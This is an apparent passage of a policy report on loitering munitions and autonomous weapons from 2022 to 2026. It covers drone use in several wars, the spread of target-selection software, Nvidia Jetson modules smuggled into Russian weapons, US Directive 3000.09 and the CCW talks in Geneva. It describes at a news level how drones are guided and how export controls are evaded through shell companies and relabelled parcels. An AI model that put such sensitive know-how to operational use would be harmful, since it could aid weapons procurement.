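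Criminal guilt is separate from state responsibility. Prosecutors normally have to prove what a particular person intended or knew, and if a drone chose its own target, they would have no pilot who had followed a cyclist for 13 seconds. A state can owe compensation for what its forces did even when nobody has committed a crime, although victims may have little hope of collecting it during a war.

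Mako also warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia investigation is a partial exception. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone's memory held terrain images and a list of what it would attack, which is more than investigators learn from the wreck of many piloted drones. They could read the memory because it was not encrypted. Russia can encrypt it in the next batch, and investigators would then depend on whatever records the launching unit chose to keep.

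## Spread to other wars and other makers, 2022 to 2026

Wars outside Ukraine have produced far less published evidence from wreckage and video, and most accounts of drone attacks there come from one of the armies involved. Expendable attack drones still played a visible part in four conflicts in 2025 and 2026. Most of the table's last column is inferred from how the weapons work.

| War | User and weapon | Reported targets | Who chose the target |
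|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | India: Harop, according to Pakistan | Air-defence radars and launchers | Probably an operator, by video; unconfirmed |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Pakistan: Turkish-made drones, according to India | Military sites and cities | Unknown |
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | Israel: small attack drones | Air defences | Unknown |
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | Iran: Shahed types | Places in Israel | Probably planners, before launch |
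| Iran war, 2026 | United States: LUCAS | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Iran war, 2026 | Iran: Shahed-136 | US naval headquarters in Bahrain, among others | Probably planners, before launch |
| Sudan, May 2025 | Rapid Support Forces: one-way attack drones, according to the army | Air base, airport and fuel depots in Port Sudan | Probably planners, before launch; unconfirmed |

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

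On 8 May 2025, a day after India began its strikes on Pakistan, the Indian defence ministry said its forces had attacked air-defence radars and systems at several places there and knocked out one at Lahore. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops. The two governments disagreed about how well the attack worked, but their accounts of the weapon and the kind of target are compatible.

If the drones were Harops, operators probably picked the targets by video, as the manufacturer describes. But India also bought the Harpy, which would have chosen a radar by itself. Wreckage could show which one India used, because only the Harop has a camera.

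India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the following night, and that the first wreckage suggested they were Songars, a Turkish design. The Songar carries a gun or grenades and returns to base, so this figure is not a count of loitering munitions. Some of the drones may have been unarmed, since India thought one purpose was to test its air defences.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

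Israel used small drones against Iranian air defences at the start of the twelve-day war of June 2025. *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine* (2026), a study by the London think tank IISS, compares this with Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers a few weeks earlier. The technology was similar, but Ukraine used drones because its crewed aircraft could not reach the bombers, whereas Israel used them to clear the way for its crewed aircraft.

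The type of target is therefore fairly clear, but how the drones were guided is not. A pilot could have flown each drone by video, a crew could have entered the coordinates of a launcher that Israeli intelligence had already found, or a seeker could have homed in on a radar's signal. Air defences are among the easiest targets for all three methods.

Iran launched about a thousand drones at Israel during the war, according to the Israeli military. Many were Shahed types, which normally fly to a target set before launch.

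### The American LUCAS in the Iran war of 2026

The United States first used a drone of this kind in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of its joint attack on Iran with Israel. The drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), is an American copy of the Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000. The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026) reports that Task Force Scorpion Strike launched the drones from the ground. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the drone attack, but an American official declined to say how many drones the task force used, what they hit or how much damage they did.

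LUCAS can probably loiter, although the drone it copies usually doesn't. Its maker, SpektreWorks, also sells a target drone, the FLM 136, that flies for up to six hours at about 74 knots. This gives a range of 444 nautical miles, or about 510 miles, which explains why The War Zone lists the range as 444 miles and Defense News (2026) as around 500. A drone with these figures could fly half that distance and then circle for three hours, but it would have no time to circle at its maximum range. The War Zone cautions that the combat version may perform differently.

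Photographs show at least two versions of LUCAS, the better equipped of which has a nose camera and a satellite link. OSMP, an online collection of verified munition images, identifies an apparent Starlink antenna on a LUCAS from the Iran war and reports that several of the drones can communicate with one another in flight. According to Militarnyi's *LUCAS*, the satellite link carries live video and lets an operator change the target during the flight. An operator could have chosen the targets of some drones in flight, while others flew to coordinates planners had set.

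CENTCOM has said that the LUCAS drones are "designed to operate autonomously", but this could refer only to navigation. The War Zone writes that LUCAS allows attacks on changing targets "while keeping humans in the loop", but this is the publication's own description, not a quoted rule that American crews had to follow.

In *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* (Altman, 2026), Michael Horowitz, who promoted the LUCAS project at the Pentagon until 2024, said he did not know how commanders had used the drone against Iran. Asked whether it could attack moving targets, he called this "a software question as much as a hardware question". So the airframe would not prevent LUCAS from selecting its own targets, but there is no good public evidence that it has done so.

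Later reports confirm further use of the drones but don't clarify how they found their targets. CENTCOM said it used one-way attack drones again on 12 July, this time with explosive sea drones as well (Egypt Independent, *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes*, 2026). Iran says it has shot down several LUCAS drones. DeCamp reported a claimed shootdown over the port of Bandar Abbas in October and noted that the United States had not confirmed it (*Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, 2026). Iranian state media claimed another in November (Press TV, *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Even if both claims are true, they provide little evidence of how the drones would have found their targets, because they were shot down on the way.

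The total number of LUCAS drones in the region is also unclear. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) gives a total for the year's deliveries, but it includes equipment for shooting drones down.

Iran fired its own Shahed-136s at targets across the Middle East. One hit the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Manama, the capital of Bahrain, and someone inside a Manama tower block filmed another striking a building. Both sites were fixed, so preset coordinates would have been enough to guide the drones there. The footage doesn't show whether Iran had aimed at that building.

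### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. For several days in May 2025, drones struck Port Sudan, the seat of the army-led government and the main entry point for aid, hitting an air base, the civilian airport and fuel depots. The army blamed the RSF and said some of the aircraft were "suicide drones".

Nobody has published the settings or memory of these drones. The nearest large RSF bases were more than a thousand kilometres away in Darfur, too far for an ordinary radio link, so a crew there would have needed a satellite connection or preset coordinates. Preset coordinates are the simpler explanation because fuel tanks and runways do not move. If the drones were launched from somewhere closer, a pilot could have controlled them by radio.

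Much of the other drone warfare in Sudan involves reusable aircraft that drop bombs or fire missiles. News reports often call both these attacks and loitering munition attacks "drone strikes", so the number of reported strikes is a poor guide to how common loitering munitions are there.

### How many states make, buy and use them

Bode and Watts counted nearly 24 countries producing loitering munitions in mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017, an increase of about three a year. Their count is too old to serve as a current total. The same pace would give between 35 and 40 producers by the end of 2026, but that is only an extrapolation, and the war in Ukraine may have sped up the spread.

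Bode and Watts's figure of at least 16 buyer states covers only the 24 models in their catalogue. It leaves out buyers of Iranian drones and of later models. Kelsey Atherton's Brookings article *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, from about 2021, names seven producers (China, Israel, Iran, Russia, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States) and four buyers (Azerbaijan, Germany, India and South Korea). These lists are best read as examples, since Bode and Watts found more than three times as many producers about a year later.

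Fewer states have used the weapons in combat. At least eight have used expendable attack drones since 2016: Azerbaijan, Armenia, Russia, Ukraine, the United States, India, Israel and Iran. Armenia is included based on Atherton, who writes that both sides used loitering munitions in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Pakistan may be a ninth, if some of the drones it sent in May 2025 were expendable.

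All of these numbers depend heavily on the definition:

- **Only weapons that select their own targets.** Atherton cites Paul Scharre's definition, under which a loitering munition searches for, chooses and attacks targets with no human able to intervene. The Harpy qualifies. The Harop and the Switchblade, as their makers describe them, do not, and the list of producers shrinks to a handful.
- **Expendable drones that can wait or search.** This is close to Bode and Watts's approach and brings in the camera-guided models. Of the eight users, Iran would drop out if it has fired only basic Shaheds, and Israel's small drones of June 2025 would be a doubtful case.
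- **Every drone that destroys itself on a target.** CNAS comes close to this by including the Shahed. FPV drones then count as well, and any country with a few workshops and imported motors could be a producer.

LUCAS shows how hard it is to define a loitering munition. It copies a drone that Watts and Bode left out, yet it can probably circle for hours, and some examples carry a camera. Whether a state is counted could change if it adds a satellite link to a drone it already owns.

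Armed groups are even harder to count. Atherton notes that some have built improvised loitering munitions from commercial drones. Others receive finished weapons from a state. The Houthi movement in Yemen has launched Iranian-designed one-way attack drones at ships and at Israel, and in January 2024 a drone from an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. A drone can hit a base using coordinates alone, but to hit a moving ship it usually needs a person or an automated system to correct its course, and observers can rarely tell which from the attack alone.

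### Weapons have spread further than autonomous target selection

Sales contracts, wreckage and official statements show that many states now have loitering munitions. There is much less evidence that weapons that choose their own targets have spread, and most of it concerns munitions that attack radars. At least six states have owned a munition designed to pick out a radar without an operator: Israel, the four known buyers of its Harpy, and Taiwan, which has the similar Chien Hsiang.

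Almost all the useful evidence on weapons that recognise targets by camera comes from Russia and Ukraine, and even that is uneven. IISS mentions claims that Ukraine's GOGOL-M, a drone that carries FPV drones, can identify and attack targets by itself, but adds that confirmed technical details are limited. None of the four wars described above has produced evidence comparable to the readable memory that investigators reported finding after the Zaporizhzhia attack.

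Secrecy explains part of this gap. The United States has disclosed very little about LUCAS, and Iran would gain if it could prove that an American drone had picked its own victims. A simpler explanation is that attackers had little need for software that searches for targets, because most of the reported targets were radars, bases, depots and buildings whose locations they could learn beforehand.

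### Autonomy as an add-on

Copying an airframe takes time. The Pentagon obtained a captured Shahed in early 2024, and its copy, LUCAS, first flew in combat about two years later. Much of that delay was bureaucratic. Horowitz recalls having to persuade several offices to find tens of millions of dollars that nobody had budgeted. The drone later entered operational use seven months after a public demonstration. But a factory still had to build every copy, and crews had to learn to launch it.

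Developers can add guidance to existing drones. The War Zone reports that the US military is adding Hivemind, software that lets drones coordinate their flight, to LUCAS. In Ukraine, the TFL-1 and Underdog modules fit on airframes from other makers. Susanin, the Russian visual navigation module on the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya, could also be fitted to other weapons, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. It runs on a Raspberry Pi-class computer, the kind that hobbyists and schools buy.

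Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has begun fitting some Geran-2s with a passive radar seeker to find and strike air defences, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). A Geran-2 with a seeker that follows whatever radar it detects would select its own target without a camera, much as a Harpy does. This would bring the Harpy's method to a cheap drone that Russia already builds in large numbers. How much the crew narrows the search before launch is unclear.

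Add-ons can also return targeting decisions to people. The War Zone's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* reports that Russia gave some Shaheds a radio link, which cut their useful range but allowed pilots to hunt for moving targets. Others carry modems that give operators patchy control through mobile phone networks. On these drones, a person chooses the target later than the planner of an ordinary Shahed attack would, and with a better view.

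Software also changes faster than hardware. IISS found that updates to drones and jammers often appear within days, and that each side can often copy the other's innovations. Research also moves between institutions. Molfar and AIN trace Russian patents on recognising military vehicles to authors including a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who had spoken in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS.

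This software does not transfer easily to every drone or battlefield. A new airframe handles differently and may vibrate enough to blur the picture, and IISS notes that visual navigation is still unreliable in low flight and over terrain that has changed. Target classification is the hardest part to transfer, because a program trained on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields would need new pictures before it could find anything useful elsewhere. Tracking software would not need them, so terminal guidance is likely to reach new armies and armed groups well before reliable target selection does. Unreliable target selection may spread soon after terminal guidance, since a group that does not care whom it hits can skip the testing.

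### How Nvidia's Jetson modules reached Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched it in November 2026 and found nine Nvidia entries among 6,377 component records. They covered seven types of weapon or reconnaissance drone, including the Lancet, the V2U, the Geran-2 and the new S-71M cruise missile. Jackson, a lawyer, stresses that these are records and not a tally of weapons. The database can show that several designs contained a part, but not how many Russian drones carry one.

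The trade predates the full-scale invasion. The investigative group InformNapalm obtained internal documents and emails from Albatros, a Russian drone maker, and concluded that the firm had worked with Nvidia since at least 2016 and used Jetson computers for image recognition in its M5 drone. UAS Vision's *NVIDIA Technology Found in Russian Military Drones* adds that Albatros received an invitation to an Nvidia conference in February 2024, after the United States had sanctioned the firm. The invitation may have gone to a long mailing list, so it is weak evidence of continuing cooperation.

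Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, but its products still arrived by other routes. Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data from the research group C4ADS, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia products entered Russia through Hong Kong firms between August and December 2023. They included the Jetson TX2, which Ukrainian specialists had found in a Lancet in March 2023. TechSpot gives a similar sum for all of 2023, possibly from the same data, and attributes it to American investigators. It says smugglers relabelled the modules as consumer gadgets and posted them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey.

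Some modules arrive inside another company's product. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U's computer was a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. Leetop may have sold it to a trader who then resold it. Ukrainian intelligence published details of two Russian and two Chinese companies that it says helped supply or assemble the V2U's components, though Jackson notes that such a list is a lead for investigators and doesn't prove guilt.

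The Nvidia module in Russia's S-71M missile was supplied recently. The module, a Jetson Orin NX, came out about a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices, according to OODA Loop, so it cannot be old Russian stock. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports Ukrainian findings that the processor's markings date its packaging to October 2025. Ukraine announced the discovery in August 2026, so the part went from the factory to a Russian missile and then to a Ukrainian examiner within about ten months.

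### What Nvidia and the governments said

In 2025 Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its Jetson Orin modules were consumer products for students, developers and startups, were not available in Russia, and were not designed for military use. It promised to cut off any distributor that broke American export controls. After the S-71M discovery, it pointed to the second-hand market, saying that "we cannot track products after they are sold".

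Both statements can be true, but the second explanation is incomplete. A processor packaged in October 2025 had little time to be sold to a first owner, resold and built into a missile by the following summer. It may well have been new when a Russian buyer got it, in which case a distributor or a distributor's customer sold it. Nvidia can investigate those sales more easily than sales between strangers on an auction site.

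In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about reports that the company's computers were in Russian drones. Her statement did not explain how the parts had reached Russia (Prokerala, *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips*, 2026). When Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December, the main subject was China. He conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarizes the questioning as covering advanced chips, a Singapore-based customer and Huang's relationship with one of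 its former executives.

Nvidia had announced tighter export safeguards three days earlier, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported. By then, American officials were also considering export rules for Jetson itself but had not decided which models, if any, to cover, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026).

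Ukrainian citizens have also gone to court in Texas to hold American semiconductor companies liable for injuries from Russian strikes, Fortune (2026) reported in May. The plaintiffs argue that the companies allowed components to fall into the wrong hands. A ruling in their favour could give chip makers a financial reason to watch their distributors more closely, whatever the export rules require.

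### Why controls struggle with civilian parts

American rules bar sales of Jetson modules to Russia but typically allow low-power commercial hardware to go almost anywhere else, so a shell company in Singapore can place the same order as a student there. Data-centre chips are easier to track because they are expensive and run in large, power-hungry installations, while a Jetson module is small enough to fit in an envelope.

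The quantities a drone campaign needs are also small. If Russia launched 30 Molniyas a day at Zaporizhzhia for a year, with a Jetson in each, it would need about 11,000 modules. At $249 each, the price in iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, they would cost $2.7 million, less than a sixth of the value of the Nvidia goods that entered Russia through Hong Kong in those five months of 2023. Smugglers charge more than the list price, but even tripling it would add only about $500 to the cost of each drone.

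Wider controls could still help. EconoTimes notes that replacing Jetson would require rewriting and retesting software, and that Chinese alternatives may perform worse. Classifying targets takes a more powerful board than following a target already marked, so a shortage would hamper autonomous target selection more than terminal guidance, at least until recognition software ran well on cheaper parts. A shortage might also lead Russia to run a poorer detector on a weaker board, which would produce more false targets.

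## National policies and the Geneva talks, 2012 to November 2026

Export controls can slow the supply of parts. To limit which decisions an army may leave to a weapon, governments have instead tried national policies and talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The best-known national policy is American, and some of its terms now appear in the Geneva texts.

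### What the American directive requires

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a department website, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Under both versions, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Much of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) concerns how to meet this requirement. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by jamming it or putting out decoys. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get new instructions from the operator. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. The armed services must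 also train the operators and have lawyers review each weapon.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. A new weapon that worked like the Harpy would need both approvals, but a munition built only to strike targets an operator has selected would need neither. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt, but only if they attack equipment. An autonomous weapon meant to kill people therefore needs the senior review, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it because of urgent military need.

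The directive sets no maximum search area or flight time, no minimum time for observing a target, and no list of forbidden targets. In 2018 the US government said the meaning of "appropriate" can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if software then picks the target. The directive therefore regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

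Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends partly on how the armed forces intend to use it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use. The safeguard on a munition with what Bode and Watts call a latent capability may therefore be an order rather than a technical barrier.

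### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, so that it keeps pace with AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking what the Pentagon would do to reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

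The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. It could have revised the text without publishing it, although the defense secretary must by law tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days.

A new version of the directive could also affect what AI companies have agreed to. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) recounts a dispute early that year between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI then agreed to supply its models. Its contract reportedly bars the military from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may forbid little,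 because the directive requires human judgment, not manual control. The Pentagon could also change the clause's effect by revising the directive, without renegotiating the contract.

Some members of Congress want more precise rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal from the summer of 2026 that would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop an attack, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. Investigators lacked such records in Libya. The panel's approval does not make the proposal law, and the records would help outsiders only if the military released them.

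The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more drones. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The early deadlines she lists concern careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, not how much autonomy the command's weapons will have.

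### Russia and China

Russia's position has hardly changed. At a CCW meeting in September 2026, its delegate argued that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate also called human control important for obeying the law. But Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. It could therefore probably claim that the drones it sent to Zaporizhzhia were under human control, because a person apparently chose the petrol station.

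China's position is less clear. In 2018 it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its working paper that year defined them very narrowly, as weapons that operate without human involvement throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting the ban. In September 2026 China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not say in its short statement whether the rules should be binding.

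### Talks under a consensus rule

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons at informal meetings, which took place from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mainly of government delegations.

CCW decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block one by objecting. If nothing passes, existing law remains in place. Governments content with that law can therefore wait, while those that want new rules have to cut their proposals until nobody objects. In March 2026 Belgium warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

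The group failed to agree on a report for 2020 and 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. It agreed on one in 2022, but the disarmament campaigner Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, called it "hollowed out". Acheson wrote that most delegations had supported a legal response, and that the report's original draft had contained many of the elements such a response would need.

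The group's instructions have become more specific over the years:

| Decision | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions at informal meetings | Three meetings, 2014 to 2016 |
| 2016 | Continue in a formal expert group | Eleven guiding principles, but no agreed report for 2020–21 |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | The thin report of 2022, among others |
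| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature | Agreed elements, September 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument whose legal force is undecided | Due in 2028 |

The 2023 wording made the work possible by letting governments draft text before deciding the hardest question, whether it would become a treaty. The group's three-year mandate was its longest so far, although the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that states wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group used the full three years and held 30 days of formal meetings. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as governments commented.

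### How many states wanted to negotiate

Supporters of new rules quote several large numbers, which measure different things:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the rolling text, in a joint statement |
| November 2025 | 156 | A resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
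| August 2026 | 130 | A legally binding instrument, at some point up to then |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The vote of 156 states showed the broadest support but required the least of them, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The figure of over 70 is more useful because it counts governments that were ready to negotiate from a particular draft. The last two counts come from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which has an interest in high numbers. Its figure of 98, which the legal news site Jurist reported, includes states that were merely open to a binding instrument.

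In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, a brief for governments, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the more than 70 states. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can have the UN Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol. If all 66 voted for a conference, they would have one vote more than they needed to start without Russia's agreement. But a government ready to negotiate alongside the major military powers may be less willing to start without them, and losing two votes would end the majority.

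### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. As recently as March, the Congressional Research Service had written that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The report contains a working description of them, along with general prohibitions and restrictions based on international humanitarian law. The group also called for "control and human judgment" in their use, and for measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

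The description depends on what a weapon can do. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, in den Bosch said the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The American directive gives more weight to intended use. Under both texts, however, picking out a particular formation counts as selecting a specific group of targets, but naming only a type of target does not.

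The phrase "control and human judgment" was a compromise. In March, according to Varella, the United States had rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations thought too weak. In September the American delegate praised the agreed paragraphs. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly. A commander who sets a search area and leaves the choice of target to software might therefore claim to have exercised both.

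Several provisions were dropped from the text in the final week. Ireland regretted the loss of language on predictability, reliability and traceability, and on legal reviews after a weapon has been modified, all of which had been in the chair's draft of 5 June. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

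Before the text was adopted, Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties a state already had. It also said the text did not require constant direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments need not share this reading, but it shows that a state could accept every paragraph while committing itself to little.

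The report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others wanted negotiations. The ICRC's delegate argued that the old mandate was over. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also favoured further deliberation.

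### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the 16 to 21 November conference with a proposal to launch negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued their talks informally to get around the veto.

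The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The states that wanted a treaty softened their demands for fear that the talks would end without an agreement, and negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

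Delegates approved a draft final document under which, according to Jurist, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the drafting is done. The group will make a recommendation, but any party can still block a treaty in 2028.

The verb "elaborate" does not indicate how serious the work will be. The 2021 mandate used it, and a weak report followed. The General Assembly also used it in 2019, when it set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. But the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The new CCW mandate at least requires an instrument, whereas the previous one required only elements of one.

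Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that it included no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to be under way by the end of 2026.

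Russia used the consensus rule most openly, so it deserves much of the blame for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But the talks probably would not have produced one even without Russia's objection, because the United States wanted a voluntary text and several of its allies also opposed binding rules.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty point out that distinction, proportionality and precaution already bind anyone who uses a weapon, whatever the technology. The attacks in Kherson support their argument, since UN investigators needed no special rule for drones to conclude that those killings were murder. Opponents also worry that new prohibitions would rule out useful weapons. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automatic identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

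This argument works well for deliberate attacks on civilians, but less well when software chooses the target. The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether an attacker can finish the legal checks at launch, and it is unclear under existing law which view a commander should follow. Austria fears that governments will answer such questions differently. Pakistan argued in March that safeguards should be judged by whether they address new problems, not by whether their wording already appears in the law.

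The American directive also suggests that general rules are not enough, because the Pentagon saw a need to add detailed requirements for testing, time and area. Opponents of a treaty can correctly reply that any government may write such requirements for itself, but a government can also rewrite them quickly, as the 90-day order showed.

Supporters of binding rules want common duties that would outlast a change of government. Singapore objects that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW, gives some support to both sides. Most countries joined it, and many armies destroyed their stocks, but Russia never joined and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

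Checking compliance would also be harder than with mines, because inspectors cannot see from outside whether a drone waits for human approval before attacking. Stop Killer Robots answers that states that still value international law should go ahead without the others. Doing so would give their armies a clear standard for buying and using weapons, but would do little to protect people in Zaporizhzhia from a Russian drone.

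The level of detail in the rules can be considered separately from whether they are binding. A detailed voluntary text that the United States and China followed might restrain more weapons than a vague treaty. Existing law seems adequate for condemning attacks like those in Kherson, but not for determining how large an area a commander may let a munition search. The elements agreed in September do not resolve that question either.

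### Battlefield cases in the negotiations

Delegates rarely named particular attacks. More than two dozen states spoke in the September debate on the expert group's report, about two weeks after The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings on Zaporizhzhia. Ireland's delegate said that armies were increasingly using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but did not name a specific war or weapon. Delegations that needed Russia's consent may have seen little advantage in accusing it.

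Campaigners were more direct, citing Ukraine in Stop Killer Robots' August brief and both Ukraine and Gaza at the November conference. Many of their examples from Gaza and Iran are serious but concern software that helps people choose targets, so they are weaker evidence for rules on weapons that choose targets themselves.

There is little sign that any particular attack changed a government's position. The number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in the first week of March 2026, four months before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, partly because a group of African states joined. Russia told the September meeting that its position was unchanged. The governments that made concessions in November were the ones that wanted a treaty. Reports from Libya or Ukraine may have influenced some governments earlier, but public statements do not reliably show whether they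 did.

Even Ukraine, which gathered the best evidence against Russia, has been discussing looser rules for its own drones. The wars have had a clearer effect on what armies buy. The Pentagon copied a captured Shahed, and Hegseth promoted his new command by arguing that cheap, mass-produced drones could defeat expensive older weapons.

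## How proposed limits would apply to weapons already used

In September 2026, the expert group agreed on elements that are the closest states have come to a common text on autonomous weapons. The ICRC and many campaigners want a treaty that goes further. None of the proposed limits is binding yet, but they are worded precisely enough to compare with weapons that armies have already used.

### What the proposals require

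According to Lundgren and Wood, the September text covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention and "in a way that results in loss of life". A weapon still counts as autonomous if people set only the type of target, but not if they choose a specific target or group.

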